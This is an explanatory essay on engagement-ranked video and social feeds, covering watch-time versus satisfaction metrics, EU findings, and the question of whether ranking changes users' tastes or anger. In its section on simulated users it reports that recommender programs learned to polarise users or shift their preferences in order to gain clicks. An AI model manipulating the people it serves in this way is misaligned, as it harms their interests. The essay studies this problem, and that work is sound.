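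## Do video feeds reward time spent or satisfaction?

Someone can watch TikTok for an hour without liking, sharing or replying to anything, so companies that run video feeds rely less on replies than X does and more on watch time. This gives some support to the popular claim that "the algorithm wants you hooked", but people mean different things by it. They may mean that a feed ranks a video higher if viewers are likely to watch it for longer, or that a company keeps whatever changes bring people back the next day. They may also mean that managers want people to lose control over their use, a much more serious charge that needs different evidence.

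### YouTube's move from clicks to minutes

Until 2012, YouTube's search results and suggestions favoured videos that got clicks. In a blog post that year, YouTube said this had rewarded misleading thumbnails on videos that people opened and then abandoned. It changed its suggestions to favour videos that lengthened a person's whole viewing session, including whatever they watched next. YouTube made a similar change to search a few months later and summed up the test results as "less clicking, more watching".

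YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and said it would also bring in more revenue for its partners. Some video makers had been shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, while others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither approach would reliably help. Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's later report that clicks fell at first but more people kept coming back in the long run.

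Three Google engineers, Covington, Adams and Sargin, explained how to rank by viewing time in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). They trained a model on records of suggested videos, each marked as clicked or not clicked. Normally every record would count equally in training. They instead counted each click in proportion to how long the person then watched, and counted each suggestion without a click once. The odds that the model learns for a video are then:

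odds = total time watched ÷ number of suggestions that nobody clicked

Because people ignore most suggestions, this is very close to the average viewing time per suggestion. In this invented example, YouTube has suggested each of three videos 1,000 times.

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched per click | Total minutes | Learned odds | Minutes per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
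| Guitar lesson | 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| Celebrity feud | 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.204 | 0.200 |

The video with the misleading thumbnail would rank first by clicks but ranks last by expected viewing time. But the feud still ranks above the guitar lesson, even if most of the feud's viewers later regret watching it, because the model has no information about regret.

A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. A paper by YouTube engineers from the same year describes a score based mainly on viewing time, so the change may have come later that year or been smaller than the phrase suggests.

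By 2019 satisfaction was clearly part of the ranking score. In *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues describe a system that predicts both engagement, such as clicks and viewing time, and satisfaction, such as likes, dismissals and survey ratings. Staff tuned the weights on these predictions by hand, and a large enough weight on satisfaction could rank a more satisfying video above a more engaging one.

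Time remained important at the company level, however. Fortune reported in 2019 that YouTube was using two new company-wide measures, total time on the site and "quality watch time", and that such measures influenced decisions as basic as staff pay. YouTube hadn't yet settled how to define quality watch time.

In 2021, YouTube engineering executive Cristos Goodrow said publicly that the company looks for "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as valued only if they give four or five. Few people answer, so a model predicts the ratings everyone else would have given. This is a real change from counting every minute, but the result is still an amount of time. A viewer who enjoys a ninety-minute film adds 45 times as much valued watchtime as one who is delighted by a two-minute video on fixing a tap.

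### TikTok's formula and its launches

In December 2021 Ben Smith of The New York Times reported on an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers had written for colleagues without technical training. It gave a simplified version of TikTok's score:

score = (chance of a like × value of a like) + (chance of a comment × value of a comment) + (expected playing time × value of playing time) + (chance of a play × value of a play)

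The report didn't give the values, so the formula alone can't show that playing time outweighs likes. According to the document, TikTok wanted more daily users, and to get them it optimised for retention (whether people come back) and time spent. So for TikTok in 2021, the company's own engineers confirmed the first two versions of the popular account.

They also wrote that a person who keeps getting the same kind of video will get bored and close the app. A company that wants more viewing time therefore has some reason to vary the feed, but only enough to keep people watching.

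TikTok's *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) gives a more recent example of how the company judges a change. X-Rec, which is unrelated to the platform X, is a new way of finding videos of one category for the shortlist. Its first version raised engagement with that category by 2.38% but made no significant difference to general engagement, and TikTok launched it anyway. The second version raised engagement with the category by another 1.77% and general engagement by 0.0111%. If "general engagement" meant viewing time, that would be 0.4 seconds in an hour, which only a company with an enormous number of users could detect.

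The label could equally cover likes or visits. Either way, the team presents more engagement as the result that matters and lists long-term satisfaction as a possible goal for a future version. This work covers only one source of candidate videos, and other teams at TikTok may well measure satisfaction.

### Instagram's minutes

In a January 2025 video described by Social Media Today, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, named watch time, likes and "sends", meaning shares by private message, as the three signals that matter most for ranking. Their relative importance depends partly on whether the viewer already follows the account.

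Meta's published descriptions of its systems fit this. *Facebook Reels AI system* lists predictions of how long someone will watch a short video and of whether they will keep watching more after opening one in full screen. The second prediction is about the whole viewing session, much like YouTube's aim in 2012. *Instagram Explore AI system* includes a prediction of whether the viewer would click "Interested" if asked. Without the weights, outsiders can't tell how much that prediction counts relative to time spent.

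Lawsuits have revealed more about the company's goals. In the 2025 antitrust trial between the US Federal Trade Commission and Meta, Mosseri testified that Instagram "hit a bit of a wall" in mid-2018, when time per person levelled off at 36 minutes, according to MLex. Other documents came out in 2026, in cases about harm to young users:

- A 2016 email gave Instagram's overall goal as "teen time spent", as The Next Web's *‘The young ones are the best ones’* reports from a trial in Oakland.
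- An email from Mark Zuckerberg, which Good Morning America dates to 2016, set an aim of raising time spent by 12% over three years.
- A 2022 list of "milestones" had daily use of Instagram rising from 40 minutes per person in 2023 to 46 in 2026, according to the Daily Journal.
- Mosseri wrote that short videos had "driven time to all-time highs", and described a personal "stretch goal" of getting on track to overtake TikTok on time spent, according to KQ2, a television station.

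Zuckerberg says the company has changed. In a deposition for a New Mexico case, reported by Fortune (2026), he conceded that he had set goals for teenagers' time and called time spent "one of the major engagement goals", but said that Meta had focused on other metrics since sometime in 2017. In the Los Angeles trial, he said Instagram now concentrates on "utility and value".

For Facebook this is at least partly right, since the company expected its 2018 formula to reduce time spent. It is harder to accept for Instagram, because Mosseri's stretch goal was about time spent, and a stretch goal is a target in the ordinary sense. The milestones, however, could have been a forecast and not a target. Zuckerberg disputed how the plaintiff's lawyer presented them and said that time spent was a way of measuring progress against competitors such as TikTok.

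None of these documents contains a ranking weight. A goal for minutes spent would affect the feed mainly through the launch tests, where a team with that goal would find it hard to defend a change that shortened people's sessions.

The documents also give more evidence of how much use Meta wanted than of what kind. The plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg began his answer with "I'm not sure what to say to that," according to Fortune (2026). People surely do use addictive things more, but they also use useful things more, so wanting more use doesn't establish that Meta aimed to addict people. In the New Mexico deposition, Zuckerberg denied that Meta was trying to make its products addictive.

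The Los Angeles case ended with Meta and Google liable for harm to the plaintiff, who had said she became addicted as a child. She was 20 at the time of the trial and was awarded $6 million, according to Fortune (2026). The liability finding doesn't separate the ranking of videos from autoplay, notifications and the other parts of the apps.

### How more viewing can leave people worse off

A company can make this mistake with good intentions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, but which has to infer their happiness from their behaviour. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

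In their model each person has two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and gets something out of each video until it has had enough. The impulsive self reacts to the video on the screen, and if the video appeals to it, the person watches another one whatever the reflective self would prefer. Four numbers describe a session:

- v is the average value of a video to the reflective self while it is still interested.
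- W is the value of what the person could have done instead.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self wants more.
- p is the chance that a video triggers the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1 ÷ (1 − q) videos on average, each with a net value of v − W. The second lasts for as long as the impulsive self keeps going, which adds p ÷ (1 − p) videos. The reflective self gets nothing from these and loses W on each. So:

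videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose a video is worth 1.5 to Ana, her alternatives are worth 1, and after each video there is a 90% chance that she really wants another. The platform then makes its videos more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Net benefit to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
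| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 83.3% | 15 | 0 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

Ana watches 40% more at a moreishness of 80% than at zero, but gets a fifth of the benefit. At 90%, a session would leave her worse off, so she stops opening the app. The company would see her use rise steadily and then collapse, with no earlier sign of trouble in her session lengths.

Longer sessions can also mean that users benefit more. If p stayed at zero and q rose from 90% to about 93%, Ana would again watch 14 videos, but her benefit would be 7 instead of 1. A platform that sees only the 14 videos can't tell which case it is in. Moreishness isn't always harmful, either. If raising it to 50% also raised the value of each video to 1.75, Ana would watch 11 videos and gain 6.5, more than her original benefit.

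In this model, return visits are a somewhat better guide than minutes because the reflective self controls them. They are still crude, since Ana keeps opening the app while her benefit falls from 5 to 1, and a company that counted only visits would notice nothing until she left. Outside the model, a notification can also get someone to open an app on impulse.

Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish moreishness from addiction. In economic models of addiction, past use changes how much a person gains from using more and how much they suffer without it. Their own model has no such effect, since Ana starts every session fresh. It can explain why people regret an evening on TikTok, but it doesn't show that TikTok has made them dependent.

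### What European regulators object to

The European Commission published three preliminary findings about these designs in 2026, under the Digital Services Act. None is final, and each could lead to a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

In February the Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It argued that constantly "rewarding" people with new videos shifts their brains into "autopilot mode", and that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as the time minors spend on the app at night, according to the press release reproduced by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reports a Commission spokesman's statement that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. Such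 long use is a reason to look for compulsion, but hours alone aren't enough to tell compulsion from enthusiasm. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (quoted in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

In its preliminary July finding on Meta's Instagram and Facebook, the Commission asked for autoplay and infinite scroll to be off by default and for a "less engagement-oriented" recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). It also considered the apps' time-management tools too easy to dismiss. The Verfassungsblog commentary *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and the decision mainly strategic and symbolic.

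The third finding, on 6 November, dealt most directly with the ranking. The Commission said that TikTok's For You feed draws people into "rabbit holes" by showing them more of whatever they watch, including videos about sadness or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials analysed about 20,000 videos and deliberately focused on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Hundreds of "what I eat in a day" videos in a row may be harmful even if a single one is not. The Commission thinks that TikTok's efforts to vary the feed don't work and that tapping "not interested" stops helping after a while.

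Martin also mentions an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, about a control group of roughly 10% of users. TikTok had withheld from them design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Companies need control groups to learn whether a protection works, but the people in them go without it.

In *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, Chan (2026) reports that TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives people "direct and intuitive control". Chan also reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to people's explicit preferences. In September, the Commission had also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children.

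If TikTok replaced viewing time with comments, it could favour arguments, as Facebook did in 2018. Ranking by explicit preferences would avoid that, but TikTok would first have to collect enough of them.

### Ranking by what viewers say

Few people adjust their feeds unless someone prompts them. Most of the platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe said that only a few per cent of users touch any control other than following accounts. One platform had increased participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. Defaults can matter even more. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes when they had to switch the setting on, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default.

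Surveys have an advantage over controls such as "not interested" buttons because the company can choose whom to ask. People who press those buttons are probably unusual, while a random sample of viewers also includes those who never press anything. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts or videos and had a model predict the answers of everyone they hadn't asked.

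These predictions are weak, however. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only around 4% of the variation. The wording of the question also matters, because people agree so readily that something was "worth your time" that their answers hardly separate good videos from very good ones. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good" and then four degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

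Even a weak prediction can improve a feed if it adds information that likes and watch time don't capture. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with people staying on the platform longer, but in early 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this. Meta has since provided some, describing in January 2026 a model for Facebook's short videos trained on answers to the question "How well does this video match your interests?" PPC Land (2026) reports that both the match with people's interests and retention improved. According to Social Media Today, Meta acknowledged remaining problems, including bias in who gets and answers the surveys.

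A video can match someone's interests without satisfying them. A person with an eating disorder might truthfully answer that a diet video matches their interests very well. Meta also wants people to keep returning, so its result doesn't show what the company would do if a survey model made viewers happier but led them to visit less often.

YouTube has faced a mild version of that choice. It lowered the ranking of videos that its software classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style, and after three weeks viewing time had dropped by 0.5%. YouTube kept the change, though it couldn't have known then that the drop was temporary. After three months, viewing time had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group.

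Averages like these can hide harm to a small group. Videos about dieting may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous for a few who see them constantly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a change to YouTube's recommendations that was meant to reduce the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it, rather than by the average user.

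## Is the ranking system trying to change its users?

Some critics say that feeds reshape people's tastes as well as respond to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), in a passage reproduced in a forum thread, *is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*. Russell argues that a system that maximises clicks does more than look for posts the user already likes: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He says people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people more extreme. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

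A feed can get more clicks when its users become more predictable, even if their interests don't get any stronger. Suppose that on half of days Ana clicks on 20% of football posts and no gardening posts, and on the other half she does the reverse. A feed that can't tell which kind of day it is will get clicks on about 10% of the posts it shows her. If she loses interest in gardening and clicks on 20% of football posts every day, the feed can show her only football and get clicks on about 20%.

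Russell argues that feeds change people, that the feeds' objectives reward changing people, and that the systems work towards such changes. The first claim has experimental support, since moving people to X's ranked feed shifted some of their political views and the accounts they followed. But this doesn't show that the systems work towards such changes, because a newspaper can also change its readers without any software learning to do it.

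### When does a changed user raise the score?

The scores that Facebook and X have published consist mostly of forecasts of how a viewer will react to the post on the screen. If r₀ is the weighted sum of those forecasts, the next-reaction objective is:

value of showing a post = r₀

Training rewards the model behind the forecasts only for matching past reactions, so it gains nothing if Ana becomes easier to predict next month.

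Reinforcement learning trains software to choose actions by the total reward that follows them. With a long horizon, the objective becomes:

value of showing a post = r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …

Here r₁ is the reward on the next visit, r₂ is the reward on the visit after that, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0, the two objectives are the same.

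In this invented example, the only reward is a click, and the feed is ranked to maximize reward over the current visit and the next one. A click on the next visit counts 0.9 times as much as a click now (γ = 0.9). Seeing a political rant makes Ana more interested in rants, while seeing a cookery video doesn't change her interests.

| First post | Chance of a click now | Best chance on the next visit | Next-reaction value | Long-horizon value |
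|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery video | 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.190 |
| Political rant | 6% | 16% | 0.06 | 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.16 = 0.204 |

The rant scores higher only under the long-horizon objective. Showing it lowers Ana's chance of clicking by four percentage points now but raises it by six on the next visit, which is a net gain whenever γ is above two thirds. A system using the next-reaction objective would not start Ana on rants, but if she came across one elsewhere and her chance of clicking rose to 16%, it would show her rants from then on.

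If the first rant had a 12% chance of a click, the system would choose it under either objective, and Ana would change either way. A participant in the forum thread raises this difficulty for Russell, arguing that extreme posts also get clicks in the short term, so training might select the same system even if the posts had no effect on anyone's views. We therefore can't infer that a feed had an incentive to change its users from the fact that it contains extreme posts and they have grown more extreme.

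A small change produces a net gain only over a long horizon. If the rant raised Ana's later chance of a click only to 10.5%, the discounted gains would take 21 further visits to make up for the first loss. The person who started the thread doubted that current systems could find effects like this, expecting noise and the easier gains from existing tastes to swamp them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), by Wang, Ryzner and colleagues at Pinterest, describes a related problem, which is that return visits are too sparse and delayed to attribute easily to particular recommendations.

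It is also unclear what counts as changing someone's preferences. Ana may have discovered a channel she likes, which is different from coming to like something she used to dislike. The long-horizon objective counts the extra clicks the same in both cases.

### What happens with simulated users

In simulations, software can learn to make this trade. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a program to make 30 recommendations in a row to simulated users. Each time, it chose between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They designed the simulated users to become keener on their own side after seeing posts from the opposing side.

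In roughly the first quarter of the session, the program identified what left-wing users liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it collected clicks on left-wing posts from these users, who were now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, posts that matched their existing tastes.

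This strategy, however, earned little more reward than a crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stayed with whichever source had done best. A company might therefore lose little by ruling out such tampering. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the program, it kept converging on the same strategy, so a small advantage was apparently enough for the program to learn it.

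Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated something closer to Russell's mechanism. The simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, which made them easier to satisfy. The researchers measured engagement, then recalculated how much the same choices would have been worth under the users' original preferences and under the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations.

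| Ranking method | Engagement | Value under original preferences | Value under preferences from a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reaction | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the next-reaction system, but its posts had slightly negative value by the users' original standards. The next-reaction system moved users' preferences in the same direction, though less far, so a short horizon doesn't guarantee that a feed won't change what people want. The penalty greatly improved the other two measures but reduced engagement below that of either unpenalised system.

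A feed that kept everyone's tastes exactly as they were would also be a poor one. Carroll and colleagues used the random feed to approximate how preferences might develop naturally, but people don't naturally read posts at random.

These results show that the incentive can affect a system's behavior, but not that it does so on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which the system would act on the incentive. They noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

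### How far ahead do real platforms look?

YouTube has used reinforcement learning since at least 2018. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that adds up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. The system is one of many sources of candidate videos, which a separate model then ranks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it the cleanest public case of its kind, but stresses that its control was narrow. A ten-hour window could reward a video that starts an evening's binge, but it couldn't directly reward turning someone into a partisan over several months.

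One improvement to this system raised viewing time by 0.85%. The old and new versions used the same reward, so the increase isn't evidence of what the longer horizon achieved.

Minmin Chen, the paper's first author, later said at a conference, "We can really lead the users towards a different state". The New York Times quoted her in an article about a young man's radicalisation on YouTube, and the New Statesman noted how sinister the remark sounded in that context. But "state" is a technical term in reinforcement learning, and in Chen's paper it means a list of numbers representing the user's changing interests. The remark still describes a change in users, since the aim was to broaden their tastes so that they would spend more time on the site.

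*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) reports a better test of the horizon itself. For three weeks, for a small fraction of users, YouTube replaced its ranker's forecast of immediate engagement with an estimate of long-term engagement. The new model had the same structure and inputs as the old one and looked ahead a limited, undisclosed number of days. Engagement rose, so the longer forecast captured something the immediate one had missed. That could have been better introductions to new channels or changed preferences, and we can't tell which from the total.

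YouTube later deployed a ranking system that directly optimises "long-term user satisfaction" (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, *Learned Ranking Function*, 2024). The abstract gives no length for "long-term" in hours or days.

Pinterest gets some of the same effect without reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues train ordinary models to predict the saves, downloads and other actions a recommendation will lead to later in the session, and add these predictions to the score. Pinterest has deployed the method in its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. Another Pinterest paper, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), uses signals of whether people return to saved posts within a day or a week.

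Pinterest also explicitly rewards one kind of change in its users. If someone engages with a post unlike any of their established interests, the example counts double in training. For instance, a person who came for kitchen designs might start saving walking routes. In a live test, the proportion of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of content rose by 0.18%. This objective rewards broadening users' interests, whereas Russell worried about systems that narrow them.

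Companies can use reinforcement learning without trying to maximise long-term reward. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use it to match the scores of an existing ranker instead. *RecoMind* (2025) describes traditional recommenders as greedy one-step models and calls the switch to reinforcement learning costly and risky.

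### How testing could select for changed users

A company's feed could end up changing people even if its model is trained only to get the next click. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) demonstrated this with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round, but cooperating earns it a full point more in the next one. Programs trained to maximize only their score in the current round normally learn to defect.

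The researchers then trained many such programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. Many ended up cooperating. Their training still rewarded only the current round, but programs that happened to cooperate scored better over time, so the selection process copied them.

Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news feed, where seeing an article made users more interested in its topic. Adding selection made the recommendations more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, because those who disliked what they saw used the service less. A feed can therefore become more accurate without changing anyone's interests if the users it predicts badly leave.

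On a real platform, A/B tests could select a ranking system that changes its users. Suppose one version of Ana's feed always starts with cookery, while another shows a rant on the first visit and more rants on later visits. The cookery version gets an average of 0.10 clicks per person on each visit, or 1.0 over ten visits. The rant version gets only 0.06 on the first visit but 0.16 on each of the next nine, or 1.5 in total. A company that compared the totals would launch the rant version, even if nobody there knew that it worked by changing people.

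Longer tests can catch clickbait that people tire of, but they also give a ranking more time to benefit from the changes it causes. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by rotating the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. That worked in the game but not in the simulated news feed. Ordinary A/B tests don't rotate rankings between groups.

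Noise also hinders A/B tests less than it hinders learning from individual posts. *SWIM* (2026) reports a week-long test on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, whose main feed has more than 400 million daily users. The test detected a 0.048% rise in a measure of whether people returned over the following week. Such a test could detect a tiny benefit from changing users, but it couldn't show that this was the cause.

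To find out, a company could give both groups the same ranking after the test and keep tracking their behavior. If the groups still behaved differently, the earlier ranking had probably changed something lasting, such as people's tastes, their habits or the accounts they follow.

Retraining can also make a feed change more people. Suppose half the recorded reactions to rants come from people like Ana after she has changed, who click 16% of the time, and half from newcomers, who click 6% of the time. If the model doesn't distinguish between the groups, it predicts 11% for everyone, so rants now rank above cookery at 10%. Newcomers start seeing rants, some of them change, and the next round of training data raises the prediction for rants further. Real models use a lot of data about each user and would avoid much of this error, but probably not all of it.

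### Does any feed plan to change people?

Selection and retraining can both favour a feed that changes people, but neither involves planning. YouTube's 2018 system does not plan in the usual sense either. It makes a recommendation more likely if similar ones led to high rewards in the records, without predicting what might happen to the user next.

Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian internet company VK, have built a recommender that is closer to a planner. Before recommending a song, it can simulate how the listener would respond to that song and those that might follow, then choose the option with the highest predicted total reward. The predicted totals rose as the system used more computing power for these simulations. The researchers tested it on recorded data from a music service, with rewards for likes and for how much of each song people heard. It looked ahead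 only within a listening session, and the higher totals were its own model's predictions rather than measurements of real listeners' responses.

A system can plan ahead without planning to change anyone. For example, it might pick a song because it goes well with the next one. To tell the difference, Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Their simulated program met that definition.

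Neither Chen and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a comparison for a real feed. Pinterest also tunes its weights to keep immediate engagement steady, which limits how many clicks the feed can lose now to gain more later. Russell claims that the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind. Software has done this to simulated users, but these studies don't show that a deployed feed does it to real ones.

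## Do people post angrier things because of the ranking?

Most of the evidence so far is about how feeds choose among posts that people have already written. If people also learn from the ranking to write angrier posts, a comparison with a time-ordered feed won't show it, because the angrier posts appear in both feeds. BuzzFeed and several political parties told Facebook that its 2018 formula had pushed them towards harsher posts, but professionals who need to keep an audience may respond differently from everyone else.

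### What likes teach

Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, looked for this kind of learning among Twitter users. They collected 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and the other half, a less political group, about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from a plane. Software labelled each tweet as outraged or not, with about 75% accuracy. To count as outraged, a tweet had to express a feeling such as anger or disgust at a perceived moral wrong, along with blame or a wish to punish.

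When someone's outraged tweets got twice their usual likes and shares one day, that person expressed 2% to 3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. For someone who writes four outraged tweets a day, that is about one extra every ten days. The researchers controlled for how much people tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets, so the result doesn't just reflect popular people tweeting more of everything. The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, who may already have learned what gets likes and shares.

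These records can't establish the cause. A scandal that lasts several days in one person's circle could raise both the likes on Monday and the outrage on Tuesday. So Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on an imitation of Twitter. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. Nine of the 12 expressed outrage for some participants, and none did for the rest. Then, in each of 30 rounds, participants chose whether to repost a tweet expressing outrage or a neutral one and saw how many likes it got. The researchers controlled the likes, and participants could earn a bonus for collecting them.

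In one experiment, two groups scrolled through tweets from different networks, one of them outraged, and then chose between outraged and neutral tweets over several rounds. Outrage earned more likes for everyone, and both groups chose it more often as the rounds went on. The tweets they had scrolled through also affected their choices. In the first round, before anyone had received a like, people who had seen the outraged network preferred the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while the other group leaned towards the neutral one.

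In the other experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes in the neutral network. People there learned to choose neutral tweets at least as readily as people in the outraged network learned to choose outrage. So people can learn restraint from likes as well as anger, depending on what the audience rewards. But choosing between other people's tweets for a bonus is very different from writing one's own, and we can't tell from these experiments how large the effect is in ordinary use.

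### Approval or ranking?

Neither experiment varied the ranking. Brady and colleagues infer that it plays a role because a feed influences how many people see a post, and therefore how many likes it can get. Their co-author Molly Crockett went further, calling the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model" in remarks quoted in the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*. But people could also learn to express more outrage in a group chat with no ranking, if their friends responded approvingly when they got angry.

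The number of likes a post gets depends on both the audience and the ranking:

likes = views × share of viewers who like the post

Suppose 200 people see the polite version of the neighbour's complaint about the cycle lane and 10 of them (5%) like it, while 8% of those who see the furious version like it.

| Views of the furious version | Likes | Compared with the polite version |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (ranking treats both alike) | 16 | +6 |
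| 400 (ranking favours fury) | 32 | +22 |
| 100 (ranking penalises fury) | 8 | −2 |

If the polite and furious versions get equal views, the neighbour learns from other people's approval alone that fury gets more likes. If the ranking doubles the furious version's views, that version gets 22 more likes than the polite one, 16 of them because of the ranking. If the ranking halves those views, the neighbour learns to stay polite, even though viewers preferred the furious version.

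To separate the two causes, a platform would have to change how it ranks a writer's posts for their audience. Turning ranking off in the neighbour's own feed changes what the neighbour reads, but not who sees the neighbour's posts. The platform could pick some consenting writers at random and show their posts to followers in time order, while for other writers it kept the ranking and hid the likes. If the first group wrote more calmly, the ranking had been encouraging their anger. If only hiding the likes made a difference, approval would be the better explanation.

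Ranking could also affect what people write by changing what they read. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues with 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube. For six weeks in 2022, a browser extension hid posts and comments that at least two in ten people would probably find rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. The extension never hid what the participants wrote, but their own posts became significantly less toxic on average.

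If reading hostile posts leads people to write more of them, this could multiply the effect of any change to a feed. Suppose that for every ten hostile posts that disappear, readers write two fewer of their own. Those two would have provoked another 0.4, and so on, so the total reduction, including the original ten, is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 posts.

Milli and colleagues showed that Twitter's ranking put more anger in front of people, and the extension experiment shows that people write less toxic posts when they see fewer of them. Twitter's ranking therefore probably had some effect on how angrily people wrote. The size of that effect is much less certain, because toxicity isn't the same as anger and the extension made a drastic change, cutting a typical user's exposure to toxic content to roughly the level of the 2% who saw the least.

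Some posters plan ahead rather than learning from likes. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024) models creators who can gain engagement by being offensive or, with more effort, by making something good. In one of its examples, offensiveness attracts quotes, while quality attracts reposts. If a feed weights the two equally, creators have a reason to choose the easier option. X's August 2026 weights counted a quote five times as much as a repost, which could strengthen that incentive, although people who dislike an offensive post may also click "not interested".

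### How much hostility would there be without ranking?

Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, shows posts from followed accounts in time order, while Meta's Threads has a ranked feed. *Fediverse Sharing* (2025) found that posts on Mastodon were more toxic than posts on Threads, though both averaged below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If ranking were the main source of hostility, we would expect Threads to be more toxic. But *Fediverse Sharing* suggests that Mastodon's lack of central moderation and looser rules explain the difference, and the two networks also attract different people.

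Bluesky also lets people read followed accounts in time order. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) found that only a small fraction of posts were worryingly toxic in any of the languages it covered, and that toxicity didn't change significantly after the network opened to the public. A network can evidently grow without becoming much more toxic, but we can't tell from this how toxic Bluesky would have been if its feeds had been ranked by engagement.

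A simulation can keep the population the same and change only the feed. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 artificial users, each a language model with a personality based on a respondent to a US election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users posted about news stories, reposted one another and chose whom to follow. Each user's feed showed ten posts at a time, five from accounts it followed and five popular ones from accounts it didn't.

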